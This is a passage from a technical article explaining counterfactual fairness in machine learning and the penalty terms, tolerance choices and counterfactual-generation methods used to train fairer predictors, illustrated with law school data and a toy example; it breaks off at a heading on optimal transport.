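# Training predictors with a counterfactual-unfairness penalty: accuracy costs, within-group ranking and biased training data

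## Counterfactual fairness and the idea of penalising its violation

An automated predictor is counterfactually fair if each person's prediction would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, such as another race or sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed this criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) for uses such as lending, hiring and insurance, where the data reflect unfair past decisions. A developer can build a predictor that meets the criterion exactly, or train an ordinary predictor with a penalty for violating it. Training then reduces both the prediction errors and the differences between people's predictions and those they would have received as members of the other group.

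### Prediction, loss and the protected attribute

In supervised learning, a developer trains a function on records of past cases. Each record contains features X, such as test scores, and an outcome Y, such as later grades. The function uses the features of a new case to make a prediction Ŷ of its outcome. A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. For numerical outcomes, the loss is usually the squared error, (Y − Ŷ)². Training adjusts the function's parameters to make the average loss over the records as small as possible. To do this, it can use any pattern that lowers the loss, whether the pattern comes from ability or from discrimination.

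The protected attribute, A, is the group membership that should not change a person's prediction. Kusner and colleagues take the choice of attribute as given in each problem. Deleting A from the data before training is known as fairness through unawareness. It fails when other features depend on A, because those features carry much of the same information.

Deleting A can even create unfairness where there was none. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. In a simple model of this example, the preference for red cars is X = A + U and the accident rate is Y = U, where U is aggression, with variance 1, and A is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A linear regression of Y on X alone has a slope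 of 0.8, so two equally aggressive drivers from different groups receive predictions 0.8 apart. A regression on both X and A predicts X − A, which equals U, so the difference disappears. The insurer has to use the protected attribute to cancel the influence it has on the prediction through car colour.

### The law school data

Much of the research on counterfactual fairness uses one set of records about American law students. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the entrance examination for law schools, followed the class that started in the fall of 1991 for five years. According to *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* (2015), the study covered over 27,000 students, about 70% of that year's entering class, and race was self-reported. LSAC's *Predictors of Bar Passage* (1998) describes rumours that very few candidates of colour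 passed the bar examination, and says potential applicants were wondering whether a legal education was worth the time and money. The eventual pass rate was 77.6% for African American participants and 96.7% for white participants.

Kusner and colleagues used records of 21,790 students at 163 law schools. Each record has the student's race and sex, entrance examination score (LSAT), grade-point average from before law school (GPA) and first-year average in law school (FYA), the outcome to predict. The first-year average is a normalised score, which ranges from −3.35 to 3.48 in the version described in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). A school might use such predictions to decide whom to admit. Kusner and colleagues assume that social factors tied to race and sex have biased all three academic measures, including the outcome. Bias in the outcome also complicates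 any measurement of error.

### Structural causal models and the three steps

To work out what a student's scores would have been with another race, one needs an account of how the scores arise. A structural causal model supplies it as a set of equations, one for each observed variable, giving the variable as a function of its causes and of unobserved background factors, U. The protected attribute does not cause the background factors. For the law school data, one of the models that Kusner and colleagues fitted has an equation of the same form for each academic measure M, where M stands for the GPA, the LSAT score or the FYA:

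$$
M = \alpha_M + \beta_M \cdot \text{race} + \gamma_M \cdot \text{sex} + U_M
$$

Regression estimates the constants α, β and γ from the data, separately for each measure. The last term, U with the subscript M, is the background factor, which is the part of a student's result on that measure that race and sex do not account for.

Computing a counterfactual with such a model takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the person's background factors from the observed features. Action switches A to its other value. Prediction reruns the equations with the new A and the same background factors to obtain new features, which are the person's counterfactual counterpart.

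Suppose the fitted equation for the entrance score gives an average of 30 for black women and 36 for white women (the numbers are invented). A black woman who scored 34 is 4 points above her group's average, so her background factor is 4. If we change her race to white and keep the 4, her counterpart scores 40. The same procedure applies to her grades. As De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, every counterpart in this model is a constant shift, so all black students' scores move up by the same amount and all white students' scores move down by it. The calculation doesn't use the distribution of the background factors.

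Abduction can yield a range of possible values instead of a single number. Kusner and colleagues also fitted a model in which one hidden variable, the student's knowledge, influences all three academic measures, each with its own random variation. A student's scores then give only a probability distribution over her knowledge, so her counterpart's scores also form a distribution. Researchers also differ on what the counterfactual should keep from the actual case. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), it keeps one recovered trait of the person but redraws the incidental noise, on the grounds that disturbances such as a distracting neighbour during homework need not recur in the counterfactual world.

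### The definition

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and protected attribute a,

$$
\Pr\big[\hat{Y}_{A=a}(U) = y \,\big|\, x, a\big] = \Pr\big[\hat{Y}_{A=a'}(U) = y \,\big|\, x, a\big]
$$

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. The subscript A = a′ marks the action step, in which a′ replaces the actual value. Both sides have the same condition after the vertical bar, since both concern the same person and draw on the same evidence about her background factors. The left side is the distribution of her prediction as things are, and the right side is its distribution had her attribute been a′. When the features determine U exactly, and the predictor adds no randomness of its own, each distribution shrinks to a single value and the requirement is simply that a person and her counterpart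 receive the same prediction.

Some critics object that it makes no sense to call race or sex a cause, because nobody can intervene on them. Kusner and colleagues answer that an intervention on race is shorthand for more specific interventions, some of which are feasible. For example, experimenters have randomised the names on job applications, which changes the race that an employer perceives.

It is harder to decide which effects of the attribute count as unfair. At Berkeley in the 1970s, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone who regards the choice of department as the applicant's own may want to leave its effect out of the counterfactual, and counterfactual fairness has path-specific variants for this purpose. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness*, remove only the direct effect of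 the attribute by holding all other features at their actual values. Their definition therefore permits an effect of race through income, whereas the basic definition of Kusner and colleagues removes both this effect and the direct one.

Counterfactual fairness does not require a predictor to be accurate. A predictor that assigned every law student the same first-year average would satisfy the definition. The practical difficulty is to satisfy it, or come close, with predictions that still track the outcome.

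### Demographic parity and the total effect

The more familiar criterion of demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group:

$$
P(\hat{Y} \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} \mid A = 1)
$$

Checking demographic parity requires only the predictions and the group labels, not a causal model. Its weakness is that it constrains rates across groups but does not protect individuals. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that admits men and women at equal rates but admits only the women who faced the fewest barriers. The university satisfies demographic parity, but this does not help the women whom the barriers held back most. Whether demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness, or the reverse, depends on the causal model.

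Violations of counterfactual fairness also need a measure. The counterfactual gap is the difference between the prediction for a person and the prediction for that person's counterpart. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, summarise the gaps of a whole population by their average absolute size, the total effect:

$$
\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lvert \hat{Y}_{A=a} - \hat{Y}_{A=a'} \rvert\,\right]
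$$

The total effect uses absolute values so that effects in opposite directions cannot cancel. Kusner and colleagues warn that a predictor could discriminate strongly against half of the individuals and strongly in favour of the other half, and still show an average effect of zero. When the features determine U exactly, the total effect is zero if and only if the predictor is counterfactually fair. Otherwise, a zero total effect is a stricter condition than counterfactual fairness, because it requires equal predictions rather than only equal distributions of predictions.

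### Fairness by construction and fairness by penalty

One way to reach a gap of zero is to restrict the predictor's inputs to variables that A does not influence, directly or through other variables. In a causal graph, these are the non-descendants of A. Kusner and colleagues prove that any function of these variables is counterfactually fair, because changing A does not change them or anything computed from them.

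In the law school data this rule excludes every academic measure, because race and sex may have influenced them all. Kusner and colleagues therefore use the causal model to infer each student's background factors, U, from the scores, race and sex, and then train a predictor of the first-year average on U alone. With the equations shown earlier, U consists of the residuals, which are what remains of the LSAT score and the GPA after subtracting the values predicted from race and sex. With the other model, U is the inferred knowledge.

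Later methods keep more of the original features and still guarantee fairness if the counterparts are correct. Zhou and colleagues average the predictions for a person and her counterpart. An earlier method, summarised in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025), averages internal representations of the two and then makes a single prediction. Swapping the person and her counterpart does not change either average, provided each group keeps its own weight.

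The other way lets the predictor use all the features but changes what training minimises. The developer adds a penalty term to the ordinary loss. This term grows with the counterfactual gaps and is multiplied by a weight, λ. At λ = 0, training is ordinary training. As λ rises, a given gap adds more to the loss relative to a given error, so training puts more weight on fairness and less on accuracy. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) describes this trade-off.

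Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, introduced a penalty of this kind because people disagree about causal models. Their example is a university that predicts which students will graduate on time to fill an honours programme. Race may affect whether a student needs a job, which cuts into study time, but experts may dispute whether race also affects study time in some other way. A strict meritocrat may deny that study time should be given a counterfactual value at all. Each causal model gives a student different counterparts, and so requires different sets of predictions to be equal. With enough models, only constant predictors meet all these requirements, and under common assumptions about noise two models can be enough. Allowing small gaps between the predictions makes an informative predictor possible again. The penalty can add up the gaps under all the candidate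 models, and the developer can adjust λ to trade accuracy against fairness smoothly.

A penalty also has practical advantages. A predictor built on U requires the causal model for every prediction, because someone has to infer U for each new applicant. Russell and colleagues need counterfactuals only during training, and they present the result as a drop-in replacement for an existing classifier. Di Stefano and colleagues, who work at the credit-data company Experian, add that a penalty suits any model trained by differentiating a loss, including the boosted decision trees they test. Their method also uses the protected attribute, which a lender may find hard to obtain, only during training.

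That last convenience has a limit when the aim is to remove the whole effect of A, not just the direct effect. If the predictor receives a single feature that A shifts, as in the insurance example, any linear function of that feature with a nonzero slope has a gap. Closing the gap then requires either using the protected attribute as an input or making the same prediction for everyone. Zhou and colleagues note that a penalty also does not guarantee exact fairness, since some gap may remain at any finite λ.

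### A running example

A small artificial case makes these quantities easy to compute. The protected attribute A is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The background factor U follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and is independent of A. Each person has one feature, a score, and one observed outcome:

$$
X = U + A, \qquad Y = U + A + \text{noise}
$$

The noise has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of both U and A. In a law school example, X could be an entrance score and Y a first-year average, and being in group 1 would add one point to each.

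For a person in group 0 with a score of 0.5, the abduction step gives U = X − A = 0.5, the action step sets A to 1, and the prediction step gives a counterpart score of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. For a person in group 1, the counterpart score is one point lower than the actual score.

The predictor with the smallest expected squared error is Ŷ = X, because the score X equals U + A, the predictable part of the outcome. This person's prediction is 0.5 and her counterpart's is 1.5. The counterfactual gap is 1 in size for everyone, and the total effect is 1. The predictor also violates demographic parity, since its predictions average 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Deleting A from the data would not change this predictor, because it uses A only through the score.

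The unconstrained predictor gives the same prediction to two people who both score 0.5, one in group 0 and one in group 1. Their background factors are 0.5 and −0.5 respectively, so neither is the other's counterpart, and the counterfactually fair predictor Ŷ = U would give the person in group 0 a prediction one point higher.

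## How the penalty is written into the loss

A penalised objective adds a cost for counterfactual gaps to the ordinary cost of wrong predictions. Write x for a person's features, a for the protected attribute and y for the observed outcome. Write x′ and a′ for the features and attribute of the counterpart, and f for the predictor. For n people, training minimises

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i,a_i),\,y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(\Delta_i),
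\qquad \Delta_i = f(x_i,a_i)-f(x_i',a_i')
$$

The function ℓ is the prediction loss, such as squared error. Δ is the counterfactual gap, r converts the gap into a penalty, and λ is the penalty weight. The outcome y enters only through ℓ, so a developer doesn't have to guess the counterpart's outcome and could compute the penalty for people with no recorded outcome. Methods differ in r, in which effects of A the counterpart carries, and in whether f takes the protected attribute as an input.

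### How the cost grows with the gap

The simplest choice for r is the absolute gap, |Δ|, whose average is the total effect. De Lara and colleagues use the squared gap, Δ², because it is smoother. Russell and colleagues use a hinge, max(0, |Δ| − ε), which is zero for gaps up to a tolerance ε and equals the excess for larger gaps.

Training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. The slope of r therefore determines how much a person's gap influences each change:

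| Penalty | Slope at a gap of 0.1 | Slope at a gap of 1 | Slope at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared gap | 0.2 | 2 | 6 |
| Hinge with ε = 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

People with the largest gaps contribute most to the squared penalty. Its slope shrinks as a gap shrinks, so the prediction loss usually stops the gap from closing completely at any finite λ. The absolute penalty keeps its full slope down to zero and can close a gap completely if λ is large enough. However, its slope changes abruptly at zero, so small training steps tend to jump back and forth across that point.

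The choice of penalty function also affects how unfairness is distributed across people. Ten people with gaps of 0.1 add a total of 1 to the sum of absolute gaps, the same as one person with a gap of 1. In the sum of squares, the ten people add a total of 0.1 and the one person adds 1. With a hinge penalty and a tolerance of 0.25, the ten people add nothing and the one person adds 0.75.

### A tolerance and several causal models

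The hinge comes from a relaxed definition of counterfactual fairness. When the features determine the background factors exactly, Russell and colleagues call a predictor (ε, 0)-approximately counterfactually fair if |Δ| ≤ ε for every possible person. When abduction gives only a distribution over counterparts, (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness requires

$$
\Pr\Big(\big|f(X_{A=a},a)-f(X_{A=a'},a')\big|\le\varepsilon \;\Big|\; x,a\Big)\;\ge\;1-\delta
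$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, at least 95% of the counterparts drawn for a person must have predictions within 0.1 of that person's own. The condition applies to each person separately, so meeting it on average across people is not enough.

Russell and colleagues use the hinge in place of a penalty that is 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. That penalty is flat except for a jump at ε, so its gradient can't guide training. They describe the hinge as its tightest convex relaxation. When counterparts are uncertain, they draw several samples for each person and average the hinge over them. This average measures how far gaps exceed the tolerance, not how often, so the developer still has to check the (ε, δ) condition after training. If the predictor is linear in its parameters and the prediction loss is convex, the problem stays convex with the hinge added, and training can find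 the global optimum.

If experts disagree about the causal model, the objective can include a penalty for each of m candidates:

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i,a_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,|\Delta_{ij}|-\varepsilon\big)
$$

Here Δ with subscripts i and j is person i's gap under causal model j. With more than two groups, the formula also sums over the other values of the attribute.

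In the running example, a tolerance lets a predictor use the score even when experts disagree about the causal model. Suppose one expert accepts the equation X = U + A, in which A adds a full point to the score. Another believes that A adds only half a point and that the groups' background factors differ by the other half. A predictor of the form wX + vA has a gap of size |w + v| under the full-point model and |0.5w + v| under the half-point model. Both gaps are zero only if w and v are zero, which makes the predictor constant. With a tolerance of 0.25, both experts can accept the predictor X − 0.75A, which gives the score its full weight and has a gap of size 0.25 under each model, in opposite directions.

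Russell and colleagues decided against assigning a probability to each causal model and averaging the fair predictors, because the average can be badly unfair to a person under one or even all of the models. Regulations might also require a bound on the worst violation. Their own sum does not fully avoid the problem, since it can be small even when the gap under one model is large, if the gaps under the others are small enough. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* uses the maximum instead. It trains several networks that generate counterparts, computes the average squared gap under each, and penalises the largest.

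### Gaps between logits

Many classifiers compute an unbounded score, the logit, and then convert it into a probability between 0 and 1. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) apply the penalty to the logit of a classifier that estimates whether an internet comment is toxic. A counterpart is the same comment with one identity word in place of another, such as "straight" for "gay". Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, penalizes the average of |g(x) − g(x′)|, where g(x) is the logit for comment x and x′ is its counterpart. With 35 identity words in training, a comment has many counterparts, so each training step draws one at random.

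The difference between logits and probabilities matters most for confident predictions. An ordinary classifier in this study rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The probabilities differ by 0.96 and the logits by about 7.8. At 98%, a small change in the logit changes the probability by only about a fiftieth as much. A penalty on probabilities would therefore have a weak gradient for this pair, even though the gap is almost as large as possible. The gradient of the logit penalty does not weaken in this way. However, the logit penalty is larger for the difference between 98% and 99.9% than for the difference between 30% and 80%, although only the second difference is likely to change a decision.

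Some counterfactual pairs should get different scores, and Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals. For example, "That's so gay" is often an insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that must score them alike may miss attacks on a vulnerable group. They tried to exclude such pairs by penalising gaps only for comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic. The classifier still scored toxic pairs almost alike, because training had made its internal representations of the identity words very similar.

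Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow includes the method. According to TensorFlow's *Counterfactual Logit Pairing for Model Remediation*, the method is suitable for testing whether words like "Muslim" change a toxicity score, but not for predictions about individuals. Replacing a word in a comment produces a complete alternative comment, whereas changing the entry for race in an applicant's record leaves every other effect of race in the record unchanged.

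### Fairness as a logical axiom

Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, write the whole objective as a set of logical axioms in a Logic Tensor Network, a framework in which statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The classifier's output D(x) is the degree to which "x receives the positive outcome" is true. One axiom is D(x) for everyone whose recorded outcome is positive, and another is ¬D(x) for everyone else. The fairness axiom is D(x) ↔ D(x′) for every person x and every counterpart x′. Training minimises one minus the combined truth of all the axioms.

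Each logical connective needs a formula. For degrees of truth u and v, Heilmann and colleagues compute "u and v" as uv, and "u implies v" as 1 − u + uv. If the equivalence means implication in both directions, its truth is

$$
(1-u+uv)(1-v+uv)
$$

The axiom's truth value depends on how confident the two predictions are, as well as on the gap between them. Two equal predictions of 0.5 make the axiom only 0.56 true, whereas predictions of 0.9 and 0.6 make it 0.60 true. An unequal pair of confident predictions can therefore satisfy the axiom better than an equal pair of uncertain ones.

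For numerical predictions, Heilmann and colleagues instead measure closeness by 1/(1 + 0.5Δ²) for a gap of Δ. One minus this value is about half the squared gap for small gaps but levels off at 1 for large ones. Its slope is 0.10 at a gap of 0.1, 0.44 at a gap of 1 and 0.10 at a gap of 3. The people with the largest gaps therefore have little influence on training, whereas under the squared penalty they have the most.

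The logical form makes it easy to add requirements. A bank that offers a loan only to teachers can state the fairness axiom for teachers alone. A developer can also write one axiom for each subgroup, such as young women or elderly men. Each axiom averages over its own subgroup, so the overall average does not hide large gaps in a small subgroup. The relative weights of the axioms serve the same purpose as λ.

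### Which influence of the attribute counts

The choice of counterpart determines which effects of A the penalty covers. In the running example, changing A together with its effect on the score changes the prediction wX + vA by w + v, the total effect. Changing A while holding the score fixed changes the prediction by v, the direct effect. The unconstrained predictor X has a total gap of 1 and a direct gap of 0, while the counterfactually fair predictor X − A has a total gap of 0 and a direct gap of size 1. A penalty on the direct gap would therefore be zero for X, the predictor that a total-effect penalty is meant to correct, and positive for X − A, the corrected one.

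Di Stefano and colleagues want to remove only the direct effect of the protected attribute A, and their predictor does not receive A. It therefore has no direct gap of its own, but it can still learn A's direct effect on the outcome through features that reveal a person's group. To counter this, before training they estimate each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with these features belongs to group 1. They then fit the average outcome in each group as a curve over this score and take the curve halfway between the two as a fair target. During training, they repeatedly fit the current predictions as a function of the score and A. The penalty grows with any remaining difference between groups at the same score, and it also grows if the predictions depend more steeply on the score than the fair target does.

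If the propensity score is exact, people with the same score have the same mix of features in both groups, so a predictor that uses only the features treats the groups alike at each score. It can still favour people whose features suggest membership of group 1, which makes its predictions rise too steeply with the score. The steepness part of the penalty has to correct this. Di Stefano and colleagues use a single score because repeated regressions on all the features would be slow. This requires them to assume that the direct effect is roughly constant among people with the same score.

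A direct-effect penalty permits any influence of A through a recorded feature, so Di Stefano and colleagues set conditions for the features. Each feature must be relevant to the task, and none may predate the protected attribute or measure a discriminatory trait, alone or in combination with others. In a financial application with race as the protected attribute, the race of the applicant's mother would fail these conditions. Any influence through an unrecorded variable counts as direct, so if a lender dropped income from the data, the penalty would also penalize the effect of race through income.

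Path-specific penalties allow a finer choice. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) leaves the list of impermissible paths to ethical standards and the domain, and defines their combined effect as

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(1,0;\rho)-Y(0)\,\big]
$$

where ρ is the set of unfair paths. In the term Y(1, 0; ρ), variables respond along the unfair paths as if A were 1 and along all other paths as if A were 0. In Y(0), A is 0 throughout. If ρ contains every path, the individual version of this criterion becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness, as *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) points out.

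Suppose that 0.6 points of the one-point effect in the running example come through school funding and 0.4 through the student's choice of courses. A developer who considers the choice of courses fair would give a group 0 student with a score of 0.5 a counterpart with a score of 1.1 instead of 1.5. The penalty formula stays the same. Where the fair and unfair influences act on separate features, the developer can also separate them through the choice of inputs. In an example from *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), the predictor uses the fairly influenced feature as recorded, but only the background factor of the unfairly influenced feature.

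Nabi and Shpitser proposed replacing the penalty with a hard limit that keeps the average path-specific effect within a small range while the model fits the data. Their method averages over the features that A influences, so it ignores each individual's own values for those features. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) argues that every feature on an unfair path needs to be averaged over in this way, because its recorded value contains the unfair influence.

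Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, also change A and hold the other features fixed, although they call the result counterfactual fairness. They apply the penalty inside a transformer, a neural network whose attention matrix contains a weight for each pair of features. One column of this matrix links the protected attribute to the other features. The penalty is the squared distance between this column for the actual record and for a copy with a different value of A, averaged over the possible values. In preliminary experiments, a penalty on the predictions themselves enforced fairness but made the model much less accurate, which Dong and Quan attribute to the constraint it puts on the rest of the network. They also removed the connections that normally carry inputs around the attention matrix, so that information about A could not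 bypass it.

If such a model's predictions are the same for every value of A, they depend only on the other features. In the running example, the predictor X meets this condition. The method can therefore fully satisfy its own criterion while A still influences the predictions through correlated features, which is the weakness of fairness through unawareness.

Penalties can also apply to explanations of a model's predictions. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) measures how much each feature contributes to a prediction relative to a baseline for each group, and adds a term based on these contributions to the loss. Training takes roughly 8 to 16 times as long, depending on how finely the method computes the contributions.

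### Adding counterparts to the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation leaves the loss unchanged. The developer adds each person's counterpart to the training data and gives it the person's own outcome as its label. With squared error, a person and counterpart with predictions f and f′ together contribute

$$
(y-f)^2+(y-f')^2 \;=\; 2\,(y-m)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2,
\qquad m=\tfrac{1}{2}(f+f')
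$$

The right side contains a squared penalty with a fixed weight, and it compares the outcome with m, the average of the two predictions, instead of the person's own prediction. A gap between the two predictions doesn't reduce any term of this loss, so a sufficiently flexible predictor that receives A has no gap at the optimum, provided the counterparts are correct.

In the running example, people with background factor U have an average outcome of U in group 0 and U + 1 in group 1. After augmentation, each group contains equal numbers of real people and copies from the other group. The best prediction is then U + 0.5 in both groups. Zhou and colleagues' method of averaging the predictions for a person and her counterpart gives the same result here.

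Augmentation is therefore all-or-nothing in principle, whereas λ allows intermediate degrees of fairness. A developer could get some of this control by giving the copies less weight. In the running example, giving the copies a third of the originals' weight would leave a gap of 0.5.

A more serious problem is that the copied labels can be wrong. A person from group 0 would have had an outcome one point higher on average if they had belonged to group 1, so the copied label is wrong for the counterfactual case. In the toxicity data, "That's so straight" would inherit the label "toxic". A penalty can also force the two predictions together, but it does not add false outcomes to the data. Augmentation also doesn't always work as well in practice as in theory. In tests by Garg and colleagues, it closed only a small part of the gap on non-toxic comments, while logit pairing with λ = 1 closed nearly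 all of it.

### One training step

In Russell and colleagues' procedure, the developer fits the candidate causal models and generates the counterparts before training the predictor. Training then repeats the following step on small batches of records. This version uses squared error and assumes two groups.

```
given:  a batch of records (x, a, y)
        for each record, one counterpart (x', a') per causal model
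        predictor f with parameters θ
        penalty weight λ, tolerance ε, step size η

loss    ← 0
penalty ← 0
for each record (x, a, y) in the batch:
    p    ← f(x, a)
    loss ← loss + (y − p)²
    for each counterpart (x', a') of the record:
        gap     ← p − f(x', a')
        penalty ← penalty + max(0, |gap| − ε)
objective ← (loss + λ · penalty) / batch size
θ ← θ − η · (gradient of objective with respect to θ)
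```

The gradient passes through both predictions, so the penalty moves the person's prediction and the counterpart's towards each other. In the running example, the predictor is wX + vA. If training starts from the unconstrained solution, w = 1 and v = 0, the prediction loss is already at its minimum, so on average only the penalty changes the parameters at first. With λ = 1, ε = 0.25 and a step size of 0.1, the hinge's first step lowers both w and v by 0.1, and the gap falls from 1 to 0.8. The squared penalty would lower both by 0.2 and the gap to 0.6. As training continues, the prediction loss brings w back to 1, because the score reflects the background factor, and v settles at a negative value that offsets some or all of group 1's advantage in the score.

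This step uses A both to generate the counterparts and as an input to f. Once the predictor is in use, A is needed only if f takes it as an input. The predictors from Russell and colleagues and from De Lara and colleagues do, but those from Di Stefano and colleagues and from *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* do not.

Without A as an input, halving the gap in the running example requires halving the weight on the score, which also halves the use of the background factor. More features can help. For example, if A also adds one point to a second feature, subtracting that feature from the score removes the gap but adds any noise in that feature.

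Small batches do not suit every penalty. De Lara and colleagues use real people from the other group as counterparts and match the groups across the whole training set. Training in batches would require a new matching for each batch, and each batch would have to be large enough for the matches to make sense.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Di Stefano and colleagues write the objective as a weighted average, (1 − λ) · loss + λ · penalty, with λ between 0 and 1. For λ below 1, dividing by 1 − λ gives the additive form, loss + λ/(1 − λ) · penalty, which has the same solutions. Setting λ to 0.5 gives the penalty a weight of 1 in the additive form, and 0.975, the largest value they tried, gives it a weight of 39. At λ = 1, training would ignore the outcomes. For high values of λ, they found it helpful to start training with a small λ and raise it slowly.

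Russell and colleagues choose λ by setting a fairness target. They train a predictor for each value on a grid and keep the smallest λ that meets the target. In their experiments, the target was for the (ε, δ) condition to hold for 95% of individuals under both causal models, and the grid for the law school data ran from 0.00001 to 10 billion. A larger λ than necessary reduces accuracy, and a very large one makes the computation unstable. De Lara and colleagues instead report accuracy and fairness over a grid from 0.0001 to 10, so the user can see the trade-off before choosing.

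Dong and Quan set the penalty weight λ from the first batch instead of searching for it. They divide the prediction loss by the penalty, round the ratio down to a whole number, and raise 10 to that power. A ratio of 3 gives a λ of 1,000 and a ratio of 10 gives ten billion, so a modest difference in the first batch can change λ by orders of magnitude.

The same value of λ does not always give the same trade-off in different studies. If a developer records outcomes in units ten times smaller, every prediction error and every gap becomes ten times larger. A squared loss and a squared penalty both grow by a factor of 100, so the same λ gives the same trade-off. An absolute penalty grows only by a factor of 10, so the developer has to multiply λ by 10 to keep the trade-off the same.

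## Where the counterfactual counterparts come from

The penalty compares each person with a counterpart whom nobody has observed. Changing only the entry for race or sex ignores its effects on the other features and can produce an unlikely person. De Lara and colleagues give the example of a man who reasons that, as a woman, he would still be 190 cm tall and weigh 85 kg, which is possible but far from typical for a woman. The methods below therefore change the other features too, and they make different assumptions about how those features arise.

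### Fitted equations

The oldest method is to fit equations by regression, as in the law school example, where every counterpart is a constant shift of the actual scores. This method requires a causal graph, which shows which variables influence which, and a form for each equation. De Lara and colleagues doubt that experts would agree on the graph and the equations for a dataset with many features. Algorithms can learn a graph from data, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and computing counterparts also requires the equations.

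Equations of the wrong form can produce counterparts with impossible values. When De Lara and colleagues applied the linear model to the law school data, some counterparts had grade-point averages above 4.0, the highest possible. For example, if the model added 0.4 points, a black student with a 3.8 would have a white counterpart with a 4.2. A constant shift also leaves the spread of the scores unchanged, so the counterparts can't match the other group if that group's scores are more spread out.

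Impossible counterparts affect the predictions for real students. The training data contain nobody with a 4.2, so the predictor has to extrapolate, and the penalty pulls the real student's prediction towards the extrapolated one. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a shift between the distribution of real people and that of estimated counterparts. They address it by also training the predictor on the estimated counterparts.

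### Normalizing flows

Neural networks can learn the form of the equations from the data. *Causal normalizing flows* (2023) presents one method, which uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network that converts a person's variables into background factors and back. According to *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025), the developer fits a single network to the observed data and supplies a causal graph or just a causal order, in which each variable can influence only later ones. In the graph, the developer can group several variables into one block without specifying how they influence each other.

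To obtain a counterpart, the developer runs the network forwards on the person's record (abduction), replaces the protected attribute's background factor with a value that yields the other group (action), and runs the network backwards (prediction).

A flow can learn that an earlier variable has no effect on a later one, but fitting it can't show that the order of the variables is wrong, because a sufficiently flexible flow can fit the same data in any order. Different orders generally give different counterparts.

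### Generative adversarial networks

The method Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues present in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* requires even less causal knowledge. The developer only has to separate mediators, the features that the protected attribute can influence, from covariates, the features that it can't. For a job application with sex as the protected attribute, work experience would be a mediator and age a covariate.

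The method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks, a generator and a discriminator, against each other. The generator takes a person's record and outputs two versions of the mediators, one for each group. A reconstruction loss keeps the version for the person's own group close to the actual values. The discriminator then receives the actual values in place of that version, along with the generated version for the other group, and estimates which is real. Training improves the discriminator's accuracy while adjusting the generator to reduce it. If this succeeds fully, the counterparts' mediators have the same distribution as those of real members of the other group with the same covariates.

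A matching distribution does not determine who corresponds to whom. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a single mediator with value m, only two solutions remain:

$$
m' = F_{a'}^{-1}\big(F_a(m)\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad m' = F_{a'}^{-1}\big(1-F_a(m)\big)
$$

Here F with subscript a is the share of people in group a, among those with the same covariates, whose value is m or lower. The left formula keeps each person's percentile. The right formula reverses it, so someone in the top tenth of one group has a counterpart in the bottom tenth of the other. The proof assumes that the mediator always rises, or always falls, with a single background factor, and that the covariates account for every common cause of group membership and the mediator.

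In the running example, a person in group 0 with a score of 2 has a counterpart score of 3 if percentiles stay the same and −1 if they reverse. Training can produce either solution, depending on the generator's starting values and the training algorithm. Ma and colleagues show that the two solutions differ on average by at most twice the mediator's standard deviation in the other group. The average difference is 1.6 in the running example but at most 0.2 in their fully synthetic test data, where the mediator's noise has a variance of only 0.01. Success on those data is therefore weak evidence for cases where people with the same covariates differ a lot.

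With several mediators, there are infinitely many solutions, so Ma and colleagues train ten GANs and penalise the largest average squared gap. If one of the ten is correct, the true average squared gap can't exceed the largest one measured, but nobody can check whether any of them is correct.

Protecting against every solution can also greatly reduce accuracy. In the running example, a predictor with no gap under either solution must treat a person with background factor U like one with −U. It can use only a person's distance from the group average, not the direction. This distance does not help predict the outcome, so the most accurate such predictor gives everyone 0.5.

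### Optimal transport

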